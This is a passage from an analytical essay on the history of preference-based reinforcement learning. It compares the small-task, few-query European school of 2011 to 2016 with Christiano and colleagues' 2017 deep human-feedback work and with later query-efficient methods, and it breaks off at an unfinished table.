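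Average performance fell after the sixth answer. The logs showed that in one run the judge had preferred a trajectory that spent much less time at the target. In a run where the judge made a mistake at the third answer, the weight of "nothing in sight" became the highest of any state, and the robot's policy went wrong but recovered after one more answer.

These results come from about thirty human answers, all given by the researchers themselves, who knew how the algorithm would use them. Akrour and colleagues call the docking task easy. The trial therefore shows that the method can work with a person in the loop, but gives little evidence about whether a stranger could teach a robot this way. APRIL assumed a judge who never errs, and this assumption failed as soon as the group tried it on a robot, a problem its simulations had not revealed. Because of this, the group added the error model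 described in the previous section and the option to answer "neither".

The same paper's second experiment, on a grid of 25 squares, returned to a simulated judge. The program chose the run that reached the goal first or, if neither did, the one that came closest. The group repeated the experiment 41 times with up to 60 answers each, and giving up to 2,460 answers by hand would have been a lot of work for three researchers. In three quarters of the repetitions, the agent had learned the task by the end. Akrour and colleagues suspected that the simulated judge was partly to blame for the rest. It gave no credit for staying at the goal, so the agent kept exploring when it should have stopped. Because researchers design the simulated judge, it can be wrong in the same way as a reward function.

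Simulation also let researchers study bad teachers. Sebag's talk includes grid-world experiments in which she could set both the teacher's real competence and the robot's estimate of it. If the robot underestimated a teacher, it asked less informative questions that were harder to answer correctly, so the teacher made more mistakes. If the robot trusted a competent teacher, the robot's skill and the teacher's accuracy improved together. Testing this with people would have required many teachers of known competence, whom a small group would probably have struggled to find.

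The group's main published claim about a person teaching a robot came a year later, in *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014). The paper reports that a handful of interactions were enough to solve benchmark problems in simulation and to program a Nao, a small humanoid robot, on board. As with APRIL, the user watched one new demonstration at a time and compared it with her memory of the best earlier one, which the researchers considered less tiring than watching two. They also theorized that users may lose interest and answer inconsistently at the start, when every demonstration looks equally bad, and near the end, when the good ones are hard to tell apart. Inconsistent answers would then lead to worse demonstrations and still more inconsistent answers. Testing this theory properly would have taken a study with many users.

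Other researchers also worked with people. In 2015, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running. The robot had to adjust its path and stiffness to make the handover comfortable. No formula for comfort existed, so a simulated oracle would have been of little use. The person receiving the bottle said which handover was better and could add a score from 1 to 10. Wirth and colleagues report that, averaged over five trials, the robot improved steadily and then plateaued after 80 policy updates. But they could not determine how many preferences the robot had needed, or how far its final policy was from the best possible one.

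In 2014, Christian Daniel, Jan Peters and colleagues at Darmstadt had people rate a robot's grasps. Because the ratings were numerical, the survey does not count this as preference-based work, although it notes that ratings also imply a ranking. Jain and colleagues, whose robot arms moved knives, hot drinks and glasses of water, had an expert score 2,100 trajectories from 1 to 5 across 35 tasks. They compared the expert's ranking with the one their program learned from 20 rounds of feedback. The program scored between 0.78 and 0.93 for the top-ranked trajectory, depending on the type of task, on a standard measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect.

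The chess studies of Wirth and Fürnkranz used far more human judgement than any of these. They derived up to 2.12 million preferences from annotated games, and the resulting program came close to a near-optimal handwritten evaluation function. But the commentators had annotated the games for human readers, often years earlier, and no one watched the program play and corrected it. The program also started from only 15 features that the researchers had chosen. The studies showed that an algorithm could learn from noisy human comparisons if it had enough of them, but few other tasks come with millions of free expert opinions. The studies also didn't test whether a person could teach an agent interactively.

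Researchers in the United States were meanwhile training agents with a different kind of live human feedback. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a physical robot several behaviours with TAMER, a method in which a person gives numerical feedback while the robot acts. TAMER also learns a reward function, and Christiano and colleagues cite it as earlier work with actual people, though in much simpler settings than theirs. A group that wanted to use human teachers therefore had an example to follow in closely related work.

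### What the human judges did in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The judges were mostly contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with a simulated oracle and with the real reward.

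On the robotics tasks, people answered 700 queries per task, and it took between one and about two human answers to match one simulated answer from the oracle. On Atari, people answered 5,500 queries per game. On most games, their answers worked as well as the same number of oracle answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle answers, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people made errors, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace, so that too many answers came from the same stage of training.

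On two tasks, human feedback worked better than the automated signal it replaced. In Ant, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, human feedback clearly beat the oracle. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this helped more than the built-in reward's bonus for staying upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback outperformed the one that Christiano and colleagues had trained on the game's real score.

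An oracle could not have produced either result, because its answers contain only information that is already in the reward. Ant and Enduro are therefore the paper's best evidence that human judges are worth their cost. The Ant comparison is not quite fair, though, because the contractors had an instruction that the oracle did not.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, while the one trained on simulated feedback eventually came close to ordinary RL. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game may be confusing to watch.

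Each of these human results comes from a single run, while the simulated curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. Training on a learned reward was also less stable than ordinary RL, so a second human run of Qbert or Ant might have looked quite different. Progress on the robotics task Hopper was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule. On two other robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, an author gave the feedback because time was short.

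The authors also gave all the feedback for the new behaviours, which had no reward function: a backflip (900 queries), a two-legged robot running on one leg (800), and a car keeping level with the traffic in Enduro (about 1,300). These demonstrations come closest to the original purpose of PbRL, and, as in the e-puck trial, the method's inventors judged the behaviour.

The contractors judged clips against a goal that the researchers had described, not against their own preferences, and the researchers scored the result with the hidden reward. Akrour adds that the instructions told the contractors to judge the actions in a clip and ignore the agent's situation, such as how many lives it had left. He also objects that spreading the queries over several people defeats the purpose of personalisation. By that standard, the experiment showed that hired strangers can communicate a known objective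 through comparisons. This went well beyond anything the school had shown, but whether one person could teach an agent her own preferences remained largely untested.

### Whether simulated judges held the field back

Christiano and colleagues also kept using simulated judges. To find out which parts of their algorithm mattered, they removed one part at a time and retrained, always with a simulated judge. Each Atari variant usually took three runs per game with 5,500 answers per run, or roughly 115,000 answers across all seven games. Buying that many human judgements to test one design choice would have been impractical.

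Four years later, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made simulated judges the standard. It is a benchmark, a common set of tasks and measures, for PbRL with deep networks. Lee and colleagues write that real human input would be ideal but prohibitive, because researchers could not evaluate new algorithms quickly. Researchers also lack access to a person's true reward function, so they cannot measure exactly how well an agent has satisfied that person. But Lee and colleagues considered the perfect oracle of earlier work unrealistic, so they built six simulated teachers, five of them with a human weakness or habit.

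The teachers start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option wins:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are two clips, R₁ and R₂ are their total rewards, and β sets how rational the teacher is. With β = 1, a teacher picks the better clip 73% of the time when the rewards differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three. As β grows, the teacher approaches a perfect oracle. Another teacher gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases, however obvious the right one is. A short-sighted teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for every step back from the end of the clip, so the first step of a fifty-step clip counts about 0.6% as much as the last. Of the remaining two imperfect teachers, one skips a query when both clips are poor, and the other calls clips equal when their rewards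 are close.

The two leading algorithms of the time learned fairly efficiently from teachers who answered correctly, even when those teachers skipped some queries or declared ties. On one difficult walking task, ties and skipped queries even worked better than answers from the perfect oracle. But both algorithms often did poorly with teachers who gave wrong answers. This supports the complaint against the school's experiments, since results with a perfect judge can be much better than results with a fallible one. The complaint applies equally to the work after 2017, and the French group had been varying the competence of its simulated teachers eight years before *B-Pref*.

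The habit has lasted. In November 2024, Akrour said that research had mostly focused on simulated users. He considered this understandable because it makes experiments reproducible, but added that little is known about how well such users match real ones. He was speaking of agents in control tasks, not language models.

Researchers kept using simulated preferences as the field grew, so the practice cannot be the whole reason the field was small before. But perhaps the field first needed one convincing demonstration with people, after which researchers could return to simulated judges without doubting that they were an adequate substitute. The 2017 paper would then have settled that doubt for all later work, and the European school's failure to settle it earlier would have held the school back.

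The record before 2017 counts against a simple form of this explanation. People had taught e-puck and Nao robots, received bottles from a robot arm and ranked the movements of simulated arms, and Jain's work had appeared at a leading conference, but no surge of papers followed. The lack of human evidence also did not deter Christiano and colleagues. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the French group's papers of 2012 and 2014, so at least one outside team thought the approach worth pursuing on the available evidence.

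The earlier human trials, which collected thirty answers or an unknown number of preferences, may have been too small to convince anyone. The 2017 paper can't settle this, because it introduced contractors, deep networks and far harder tasks all at once. A video of a simulated robot doing backflips would probably have impressed people more than an e-puck parking next to another robot, even if the same number of humans had judged both.

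Simulated judges probably made the school somewhat less credible, especially to anyone who wanted to use the method on real people. Their great advantage is that different groups can run exactly the same test, but the school did not make full use of it. Wirth and colleagues report that papers changed the standard tasks, added noise or used different features, so even results on the same task were usually not comparable. The school therefore lacked both persuasive evidence from human trials and a common benchmark on which one group could show that it had improved on another.

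## The second explanation: small tasks and no deep networks

In the mountain car task, one of the school's standard tests, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a steep valley. It cannot drive straight up, so it has to roll back and forth until it has enough momentum. Two numbers, the car's position and speed, describe the situation completely. The agent can accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or do neither.

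Most of the other tasks were about as small. In the pendulum task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a half-metre pole upright. Variants include cart-pole balancing, where the cart's position also matters, and swing-up, where the pole starts hanging down. In bicycle balance, the agent has to keep a simulated bicycle from falling over, and in grid worlds, it moves from square to square towards a goal.

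The simulated cancer treatment sounds more ambitious, but it too has only two state variables, the tumour's size Y and the drug's toxicity X. Each month the agent picks a dose D between 0 and 1. As long as there is a tumour, the next month's values are

Y′ = Y + 0.15 max(X, X₀) − 1.2(D − 0.5)

X′ = X + 0.1 max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2(D − 0.5),

where X₀ and Y₀ are the values at the start of treatment. For a patient who starts with a tumour of size 1.3 and no toxicity, a dose of 0.7 gives a tumour of 1.06 and a toxicity of 0.37 after one month. The full dose gives 0.70 and 0.73. The patient may also die, with a risk that rises with the sum of the two values.

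According to the second explanation, such tasks were too small to interest many people, and the school could not move on to larger ones without deep networks. Some direct evidence of how outsiders saw these tasks comes from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues included a pendulum among their eight robotics tasks because it was "representative of the complexity of tasks studied in prior work". Their other tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games that the agent had to learn from the screen.

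### What the methods achieved

Akrour and colleagues, the French group, wanted their 2011 method, preference-based policy learning (PPL), to work without a simulator, but they ran the experiments in one so that others could reproduce them. The smallest task was a four-by-four grid, where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and stay there. PPL found its first perfect policy after about 30 demonstrations. Novelty search, a method that ignores the judge and keeps trying behaviour unlike anything it has tried before, needed only about 20. PPL made better use of what it had found, producing about 25 perfect policies in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with two for novelty search. Still, on a task this small, an agent can find a perfect policy by chance before it has learned what the judge wants.

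The maze was a better test: a robot had to get to the far end using infrared sensors with a range of only six centimetres, so all open floor looked the same to it. PPL succeeded after 39 demonstrations on average. The same search without a learned utility took 140 because it needed the judge to assess every policy it tried, and novelty search did worse than either. In a third experiment, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and PPL was about ten times as fast as the search without a utility.

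Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL, the French group's 2012 algorithm, on the mountain car and the cancer simulation. APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 answers on both tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning had found the best treatment policy in its second round and the best driving policy after seven rounds on average. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary optimiser, did not catch up on either task in the time allowed. These figures are averages over 101 runs, and so many repetitions were practical because the tasks were small.

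Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether ranking all the actions in a state works better than looking for the single best one. They gave the pendulum and the mountain car 3, 5, 9 or 17 levels of force, and counted a policy as successful if it balanced the pendulum for more than 1,000 steps or got the car out of the valley in fewer than 75. As the number of actions grew, the older method of looking for the best action succeeded less often, while the ranking method's success rate held roughly steady. These results are good evidence for ranking as a learning technique but little evidence about tasks without a reward, because the program derived every preference from a reward.

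Fürnkranz and colleagues' cancer experiment was closer to the school's purpose. They ranked any treatment that the patient survived above any that she did not. If she survived both, they ranked one above the other only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size, and otherwise left the pair unranked. The program learned from 1,000 simulated patients and then treated 200 new ones. Its policy led to statistically significantly fewer deaths than a random dose or any of four constant doses. However, they did not compare it with the reward-based policy from the paper that had introduced the simulation, so the results do not show whether dropping the reward made the policy worse.

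APRIL's cancer results can't be compared directly with those of Fürnkranz and colleagues, even though both come from the same simulation. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated patients for six months with one of four doses, and drew each patient's initial condition at random. The French group treated them for twelve months with any dose between 0 and 1, always started from the same condition, and added random noise. Its simulated judge preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, the kind of trade-off that Fürnkranz and colleagues had refused to make. Wirth and colleagues had cases like this in mind when they wrote that results from different papers were usually not directly comparable. Without comparable results, nobody could tell from one paper to the next whether the methods were getting better.

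The tasks were ordinary for their time. Fürnkranz and colleagues took the pendulum and the mountain car from a 2008 paper on RL with rewards, and APRIL's version of the mountain car came from a 2010 paper of the same kind. An RL researcher in 2011 or 2012 would probably not have dismissed a method because it had been tested only on the mountain car. The tasks seemed small later, after deep networks had learned to play Atari games.

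### Why the methods stayed on small tasks

Nearly all the utilities the school learned were linear in their features. Such a utility cannot express that the value of one feature depends on another. Suppose an agent playing a ball game should keep its paddle level with the ball, and there are only two rows. The utility adds a₁ or a₂ points for the ball's row to b₁ or b₂ points for the paddle's row. When the ball is in row 1, the paddle should be there too, so a₁ + b₁ must exceed a₁ + b₂, which means b₁ > b₂. When the ball is in row 2, the same reasoning gives b₂ > b₁, so no weights can satisfy both conditions.

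A researcher can get around this by adding a feature that is 1 when the paddle and the ball are level and 0 otherwise. But she must know in advance what matters in the game, which Wirth and colleagues say shifts the problem to the user. It also undermines one of the reasons for using preferences, which was to let people without technical knowledge train an agent.

The school's solution was kernels, which score a situation by its similarity to earlier ones. The number of reference situations they need grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With ten along each dimension, the mountain car task needs 100 for its two dimensions, while a robot described by twelve numbers would need a trillion. Real agents need fewer because they visit only a small part of the possible situations, but the number still grows with the dimensions. Wirth and colleagues conclude that kernel methods need a lot of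 computation and do not scale well to spaces with many dimensions. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents received four images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers.

The number of policy parameters also limited the search for policies. The French group's evolution strategy gets one number from each run, however long the run is, and a random change to all the parameters is less likely to help when there are more of them. According to Wirth and colleagues, methods that search directly among policy parameters are usually limited to fewer than a hundred.

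The survey's conclusion describes the complexity of the learning problem as apparently the most substantial difficulty. Existing methods needed either a large number of preferences or well-defined features, and finding good features takes expert knowledge, "if possible at all". The survey also acknowledges that the tasks had been of limited complexity, and suggests that deep RL could produce policies that work directly from sensor readings. This is the best evidence for the second explanation, since it comes from leading members of the school and counts against their own methods.

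It is partly hindsight, though. Wirth and colleagues submitted the survey in December 2016 and revised it in November 2017, five months after Christiano and colleagues published their results, which the final version discusses. The passage recommending deep RL cites only papers from 2015 and 2016, so it may well come from the first version. Even if it does, it would show what the school thought at the end of the period, not in 2012.

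### The networks the school did use

The school did use neural networks. To rank the actions on the pendulum and the mountain car, Fürnkranz and colleagues used one network for each pair of actions, so with 17 actions the policy consisted of 136 networks. They took these from a standard software library and kept the default settings. The French group's controllers were also networks, with 121 adjustable weights for the maze robot, 37 for the mountain car and 397 for the cancer treatment. Two of the three exceeded the survey's limit of a hundred.

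But these networks were small and had few inputs. Each of the French controllers had a single hidden layer between the input and the output, whereas a deep network has many layers and can build its own features from raw images. The cancer controller had 99 units in its hidden layer, but all of them took the same two numbers as input.

The French group also had a reason not to learn preferences over network weights, since a tiny change to the weights can greatly change a robot's behaviour. In the maze, a utility learned over the weights gave no advantage over asking the judge about every policy. In the APRIL paper, Akrour and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because competent policies need many parameters, but nobody can learn a utility over that many parameters from a few dozen answers.

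The French group's argument is a sound reason not to use a network's weights as the input to a utility, but it doesn't rule out using a network as the utility. A network can score what the robot does without taking the policy's weights as input, which is how Christiano and colleagues used one in 2017.

Christiano and colleagues did not need a deep network to learn the reward on the robotics tasks. They point out in a footnote that the true rewards in these tasks are all second-degree polynomials of the input features, so a simpler method would have been enough. With 20 features, there are 210 squares and products, and a utility that is linear in all 230 quantities can represent the reward exactly. The school had known how to fit a linear utility since 2011. So for walking and hopping robots, the school mainly lacked a way to train a policy for a body with dozens of degrees of freedom.

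By 2016 the Darmstadt group was close to a method that used deep networks. Its algorithm in that year's AAAI paper limited how much the policy could change at each step. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, does much the same for deep networks, and Wirth and colleagues describe the two as working comparably. To move to TRPO, the group would have had to replace its kernels and its separate estimate of long-term value with networks. That would have been a large practical change, but it would not have required a new theory of preferences.

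### When the tools became available

Christiano and colleagues relied on algorithms and software that other researchers had published in the preceding years. This earlier work included deep Q-learning, which they did not use for training but which first showed that a network could learn Atari games from the screen.

| Tool | What it offered | Published | Time before June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | learning Atari games from images | December 2013; in *Nature*, February 2015 | 3½ years; 2 years and 4 months |
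| TRPO | steadier training of network policies, including for simulated robots | 2015 | about 2 years |
| A3C | faster training by playing many copies of a game at once | 2016 | about 1 year |
| OpenAI Gym | a common interface to many test tasks | June 2016 | 1 year |

Seven of the school's eleven papers in the survey's overview appeared by the end of 2013, and nine by the end of 2014. The school could not have used these tools for most of its active life because they did not exist yet. Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a mountain car in 2012, before anyone had trained a deep network to play Atari, so it is unfair to blame them for choosing a small task.

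Deep Q-learning gives the longest window, but it was probably not the best fit for learning from preferences, because the learned reward keeps changing as new answers arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose TRPO and a version of A3C because they expected such methods to handle a changing reward better. Counting from those methods instead, the window was about two years for robotics and one for Atari.

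Few members of the school were still working on preferences by then. The French group's last paper in the overview dates from 2014, and the school's only 2015 paper there was on chess. The AAAI paper followed in early 2016, so most of the work on it must have taken place when TRPO was at most about a year old. Adopting a new family of algorithms within months, near the end of a doctoral project, would have been quick for any academic group. The delay looks longer for the field as a whole, because anyone could have combined preferences with TRPO from 2015 on, and the survey's overview contains no such attempt before Christiano and colleagues'.

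The lack of deep networks explains the small scale of the school's experiments well, at least until 2014, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of outside interest. Two earlier projects had handled substantial tasks without attracting many followers. Jain and colleagues taught simulated robot arms 35 household tasks with a linear utility in 2013, and Wirth and Fürnkranz built a program that played chess. Both projects avoided the hard part of RL, since the robot arms used a planning program that could predict how the arm would move and the chess program was given the rules. A linear utility could therefore work on a substantial task when a person supplied the features and the program could already predict the consequences of its actions.

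### Whether money was the barrier

Deep learning has a reputation for being expensive, but a university group could probably have afforded an Atari run like those of Christiano and colleagues, which cost about $61 by their figures. They rented a virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card for about $700 a month, and training took about a day, or roughly $25. The 5,000 or so answers took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

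A paper needs many more runs than one. There were seven Atari games, and each curve averages three runs, except the curves for human judges, which show one. Human judges therefore account for 7 runs, ordinary RL for 21, and simulated judges with 3,300 and 5,500 answers for another 42. The tests that removed or changed one part of the method at a time add about 104. The total is roughly 174 runs, or $4,350 of computing at the paper's rate, not counting several hundred runs on the robotics tasks, for which the paper gives no price.

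This sum also leaves out failed attempts and early tuning. Christiano and colleagues mention early experiments that led them to modify the basic method, but not how many they ran. The largest omission is probably people's time. The paper has six authors, and someone had to build the system that cut clips from the agent's runs, sent them to contractors and fed the answers back while training continued. Even if computing actually cost several times $4,350, it probably cost much less than the salaries. The minimum-wage figure may also differ from what the contractors earned.

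The Darmstadt group had access to a high-performance computer, the Lichtenberg Cluster, on which Wirth and Fürnkranz ran a project on preference-based RL in 2015. They wrote that the work needed "a high computational budget", partly because of the amount of data and partly because the algorithms had many parameters, which took many experiments to tune. They were describing the project for a computing centre, so they had reason to stress how much computing they needed, and they didn't specify how many hours or what hardware they used. A cluster of ordinary processors is also less useful for deep networks than one with graphics cards. Still, a group with an allocation on such a machine could probably have afforded a few runs at $25 each.

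The school's experiments were not always computationally light either. At the largest settings in the pendulum study, the program tried 17 actions in each of 200 states, simulated up to 200 runs per action and let each run last up to 1,500 steps. One round of policy improvement could therefore take up to about a billion steps, roughly 20 times the 50 million on which Christiano and colleagues trained an Atari agent. A pendulum step needs far less computation, since it involves a little arithmetic, while an Atari step requires running a game emulator and a network that processes images. But the groups were evidently willing to use computing time for large numbers of simulated runs.

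Know-how was probably scarcer than money. Christiano and colleagues used settings for TRPO and A3C that others had already found to work well, and they had close ties to the people who developed the tools. Shane Legg, one of the six authors, had co-written the *Nature* paper on deep Q-learning. Christiano and Dario Amodei had written a 2016 paper with John Schulman, first author on the TRPO paper, and OpenAI had built Gym. A doctoral student in Darmstadt could read the same publications, but would have had to learn by trial and error things that the laboratories' staff could ask a colleague about.

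She would also have had to accept a method that needed far more answers from the judge. Wirth and colleagues credit Christiano's deep network with overcoming the scaling problems of kernels, but object that it "requires a high amount of preferences".

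## The third explanation: the aim of asking few questions

The objection that Christiano's method needs too many answers goes back to a decision the French group made at the start. In the introduction to their 2011 paper, Akrour and colleagues set a limit on the expert's work, saying that a robot should become competent after a number of rankings "of the order of a few dozen to a couple hundred". They cited no measurement for this range, so it is best read as a guess about how long one expert would stay patient.

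The guess suited the swarm robots that Akrour and colleagues had in mind. They didn't expect a good simulator of a swarm any time soon, so the robots would have to try out policies in the real world, with a person there to judge the results. Swarms were also the focus of Symbrion, the European project that funded Akrour's work.

The group also worked with partners at Kyushu University in Japan on a way to learn without asking the judge any questions. In *Direct Value Learning*, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues list "experimenter time and robot fatigue" as drawbacks of experiments on real robots. To teach one robot to follow another, they placed it behind the leader, let both drive straight ahead, and recorded what the follower's camera saw as the two drifted apart. Because the follower's position nearly always got worse, the program could treat every earlier image in a recording as better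 than every later one. Eleven recordings of about a minute each yielded nearly 90,000 comparisons.

The result was modest. In about 40% of the tests, the trained robot kept up with the leader for more than 60 time steps, while a robot that only drove straight ahead lost it after 53 steps on average. The tests were harder, though, because the leader now turned to avoid obstacles. The method also works only for tasks in which a robot left to itself gets further from success over time.

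### How the budget shaped the algorithms

Akrour and colleagues explain that with so few rankings, the learned utility had to improve quickly, so they needed carefully designed features to describe the robot's behaviour. Forty yes-or-no answers contain at most 40 bits of information, which is very little for setting the weights of several hundred sensor states, let alone the many thousands of weights in a deep network.

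Asking few questions also justified using a lot of computation to choose each one. To choose which cancer treatment policy to show next, the 2012 algorithm APRIL simulated 11 treatments for every candidate policy, which meant solving 22 optimisation problems per candidate.

Comparing whole runs fitted the aim of asking few questions, because one answer then covers everything the robot did. It also suited swarms, whose success may be visible only at the end. In the closing sections of both papers, Akrour and colleagues mention that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run. But they proposed having the program work out which fragment had mattered instead of asking the expert about fragments.

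The group's method asked fewer questions but needed much more robot time. In a simulated maze, the robot tried about 2,600 policies on its own between its 39 demonstrations, and each run lasted 2,000 time steps. At four steps a second, the rate of the camera in the group's later e-puck trial, those runs would take a real robot 15 days. The simpler search without a learned utility, with its 140 demonstrations, would take 19 hours, but the judge would have to watch throughout.

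Whether this is a good trade depends on how many robots are available. Seven robots could test the seven candidates in each round at the same time, which would cut the 15 days to about two. Two days might be acceptable to save the expert 14 hours of watching, and a swarm would have enough robots to do this. With one robot and a student willing to watch for the extra hours, the simpler search would probably be better.

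Wirth and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their survey. They write that queries take a lot of human work, whereas a robot can often produce new runs mostly by itself. They criticise several algorithms for ignoring this difference and requiring the expert to compare every pair of runs. The papers they name include two by Busa-Fekete's group and two by Wirth and Fürnkranz.

The aim of asking few questions guided the French group and the Darmstadt algorithm of 2016, but not the whole school. The Marburg–Darmstadt work on ranking actions used more simulated runs than a person could have judged, and the chess program learned from up to 2.12 million preferences. If asking few questions had held the French work back, these other projects should have attracted more followers, but they did not.

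### Counting questions or counting minutes

Wirth and colleagues report that the leading methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on the standard toy tasks. Christiano and colleagues collected far more in 2017, with 700 answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game, but each of their questions was much smaller than those asked in 2011.

In the maze, the expert had to place each new policy in a ranking of all the earlier ones. She could compare it with the policy in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Even with this method, ranking 39 demonstrations could take up to about 170 comparisons. Watching the 39 runs at four steps a second would also take 5.4 hours, although she could speed up a recording.

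Christiano's contractors judged clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. At that speed, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues reported between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per experiment, so the contractors probably took close to three seconds per answer. Judging thousands of Atari clips might therefore have taken no longer than watching 39 trips through a maze.

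The researchers had chosen the length of the clips with the judges' time in mind. Judges spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, but for longer clips the time per question grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The program learned more per question from a longer clip but less per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip at which the time had begun to grow in proportion. In the robotics tasks, the program would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results with single frames.

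A researcher who counts only questions has no reason to shorten them. The French group measured its progress in calls to the expert or in bits of information, and by either measure a question about a long run tends to be better than one about a short clip. Christiano and colleagues reported gathering about 100 times as many comparisons as the French papers of 2012 and 2014, but using less than 10 times as much human time. The time figure must be an estimate, because a program gave nearly all the answers in the French experiments, and those answers took no human time.

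### Which resource was scarce

Christiano's group also aimed to ask as few questions as possible, and its method collected judgements on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The two groups disagreed about when to stop reducing the number of questions. A method that needed no answers would have reduced the cost of an Atari run only from $61 to $25, and Christiano's group concluded that reducing feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns.

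If they were right, the school had tried to save the wrong resource. Any of the groups could have had someone answer questions for a few hours, and would have collected hundreds or thousands of answers about short clips. With that many answers, a program can fit a much more flexible utility than with 40.

But the calculation assumes that experience is easy to collect and that strangers can judge the behaviour. The first assumption fails for real robots. Christiano and colleagues write that learning to play an Atari game well takes thousands of hours of experience. A simulator can run many copies of a game at once, faster than real time, but a single physical robot needs six weeks of nonstop driving to collect a thousand hours. More answers would not have made deep RL practical for the swarm robots of 2011. Asking few questions also remains an aim in robotics. *A Scoping Review and Experimental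 Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which covers robots that work alongside people, describes the goal as learning quickly with "as little feedback as possible".

Personal preferences violate the second assumption. In his 2024 lecture, Akrour described a project on crop management, in which an agent decides when to plant and when and how much to water and fertilise. The agent learns in a simulator that models the growth of 42 crops, so it can easily try out policies. But farmers may weigh the harvest against the water and fertiliser differently, so each would have to teach the agent separately. Akrour said that current deep methods need 500 or more answers, which he thought was probably too many for this task. Several farmers could not share the work, as the contractors did in 2017, because the agent would then learn a mixture of their preferences, which might suit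 none of them.

But one person can sometimes give 500 answers. Christiano and colleagues gave the 900 answers for their simulated backflips in less than an hour. Clips of a second or two are enough to judge a backflip, but a farmer has to compare the outcomes of whole seasons. If each comparison takes her a minute, 500 answers take more than eight hours. Akrour's objection is therefore stronger where a judge must see the whole outcome than where she can recognise good behaviour at a glance. He also has a stake in this, since his project aims to build the methods he says are missing.

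The French group was therefore right to ask few questions when working with robots or with preferences that only one person can state. It was probably wrong to apply the same limit to simulated tasks, where a judge could have answered far more questions about shorter stretches of behaviour. The limit probably did its harm indirectly, because a group that expects 40 answers has no reason to try a utility that needs 700, even after the tools to train one become available. It is unlikely to have put people off directly, since few users would reject a method because it required too few answers.

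### Whether later methods closed the gap

Since 2017, much of the work on deep PbRL has tried to bring the number of questions back down. PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, first rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, before anyone judges its behaviour. Without this phase, the first questions would compare clips of an agent moving at random, which are hard to rank and provide little information. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of old experience whenever the reward model changes, much as the Darmstadt algorithm of 2016 did.

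Christiano's method selected clips for which several reward models gave differing predictions. Akrour considers this too exploratory, because an agent doesn't need an accurate reward for behaviour it will never choose. He cites work by Hu and colleagues (2024) on what they call query–policy misalignment. They picked clips at random from the agent's most recent runs and still got better results than earlier methods. But Akrour wonders whether people would find these clips hard to rank, because recent runs come from similar policies.

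*SENIOR* (2025) deals with this problem by choosing pairs of clips whose movements differ clearly, so people can compare them more easily. It also directs the agent's exploration towards states the judge seems to care about.

The largest claimed reduction in questions comes from *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). Its reward model is also trained to predict what will happen after each action. This training can use everything the agent experiences and doesn't need a judge. A final linear layer then turns the resulting description of the situation into a reward that fits the judge's answers. The French group's clusters of sensor readings were a much simpler version of the same idea.

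Metcalf and colleagues state that their method does as well with 50 answers as existing methods do with 500. Their own results are a little less favourable. They score each method by the true reward its agent collects during training, as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward collects. On three simulated tasks (a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running robot), the existing method PEBBLE scored 0.21, 0.38 and 0.35 with 50 answers. One version of the new method scored much higher with the same number, at 0.66, 0.65 and 0.63. With 500 answers, PEBBLE scored 0.74, 0.56 and 0.86, which beats the new method's 50-answer scores on two of the three tasks.

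The saving also depended on the task. Metcalf and colleagues used 2,500 or 10,000 answers to train a robot arm to press a button and to sweep an object into a hole. The version that had done well at walking failed completely on both tasks. With 10,000 answers, the other version scored 0.65 on the button task and 0.47 on the sweeping task. A person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 8 to 14 hours to give 10,000, but simulated teachers gave all the answers in these experiments.

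Studies with people often use far fewer queries, but the robot starts with much more information. In *CRED* (2026), people answered six queries per task, and the researchers ran the learned rewards on physical robots. For the tabletop task, the program had to find only four weights: one for the length of the path, and one each for passing over fruit, accessories and electronics. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answered ten queries for each of two tasks. The robot's reward lacked information about one feature, such as how to behave around a laptop, and in some conditions an explanation told participants which feature it was.

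| Work | Answers per task | Who answered | What the program learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
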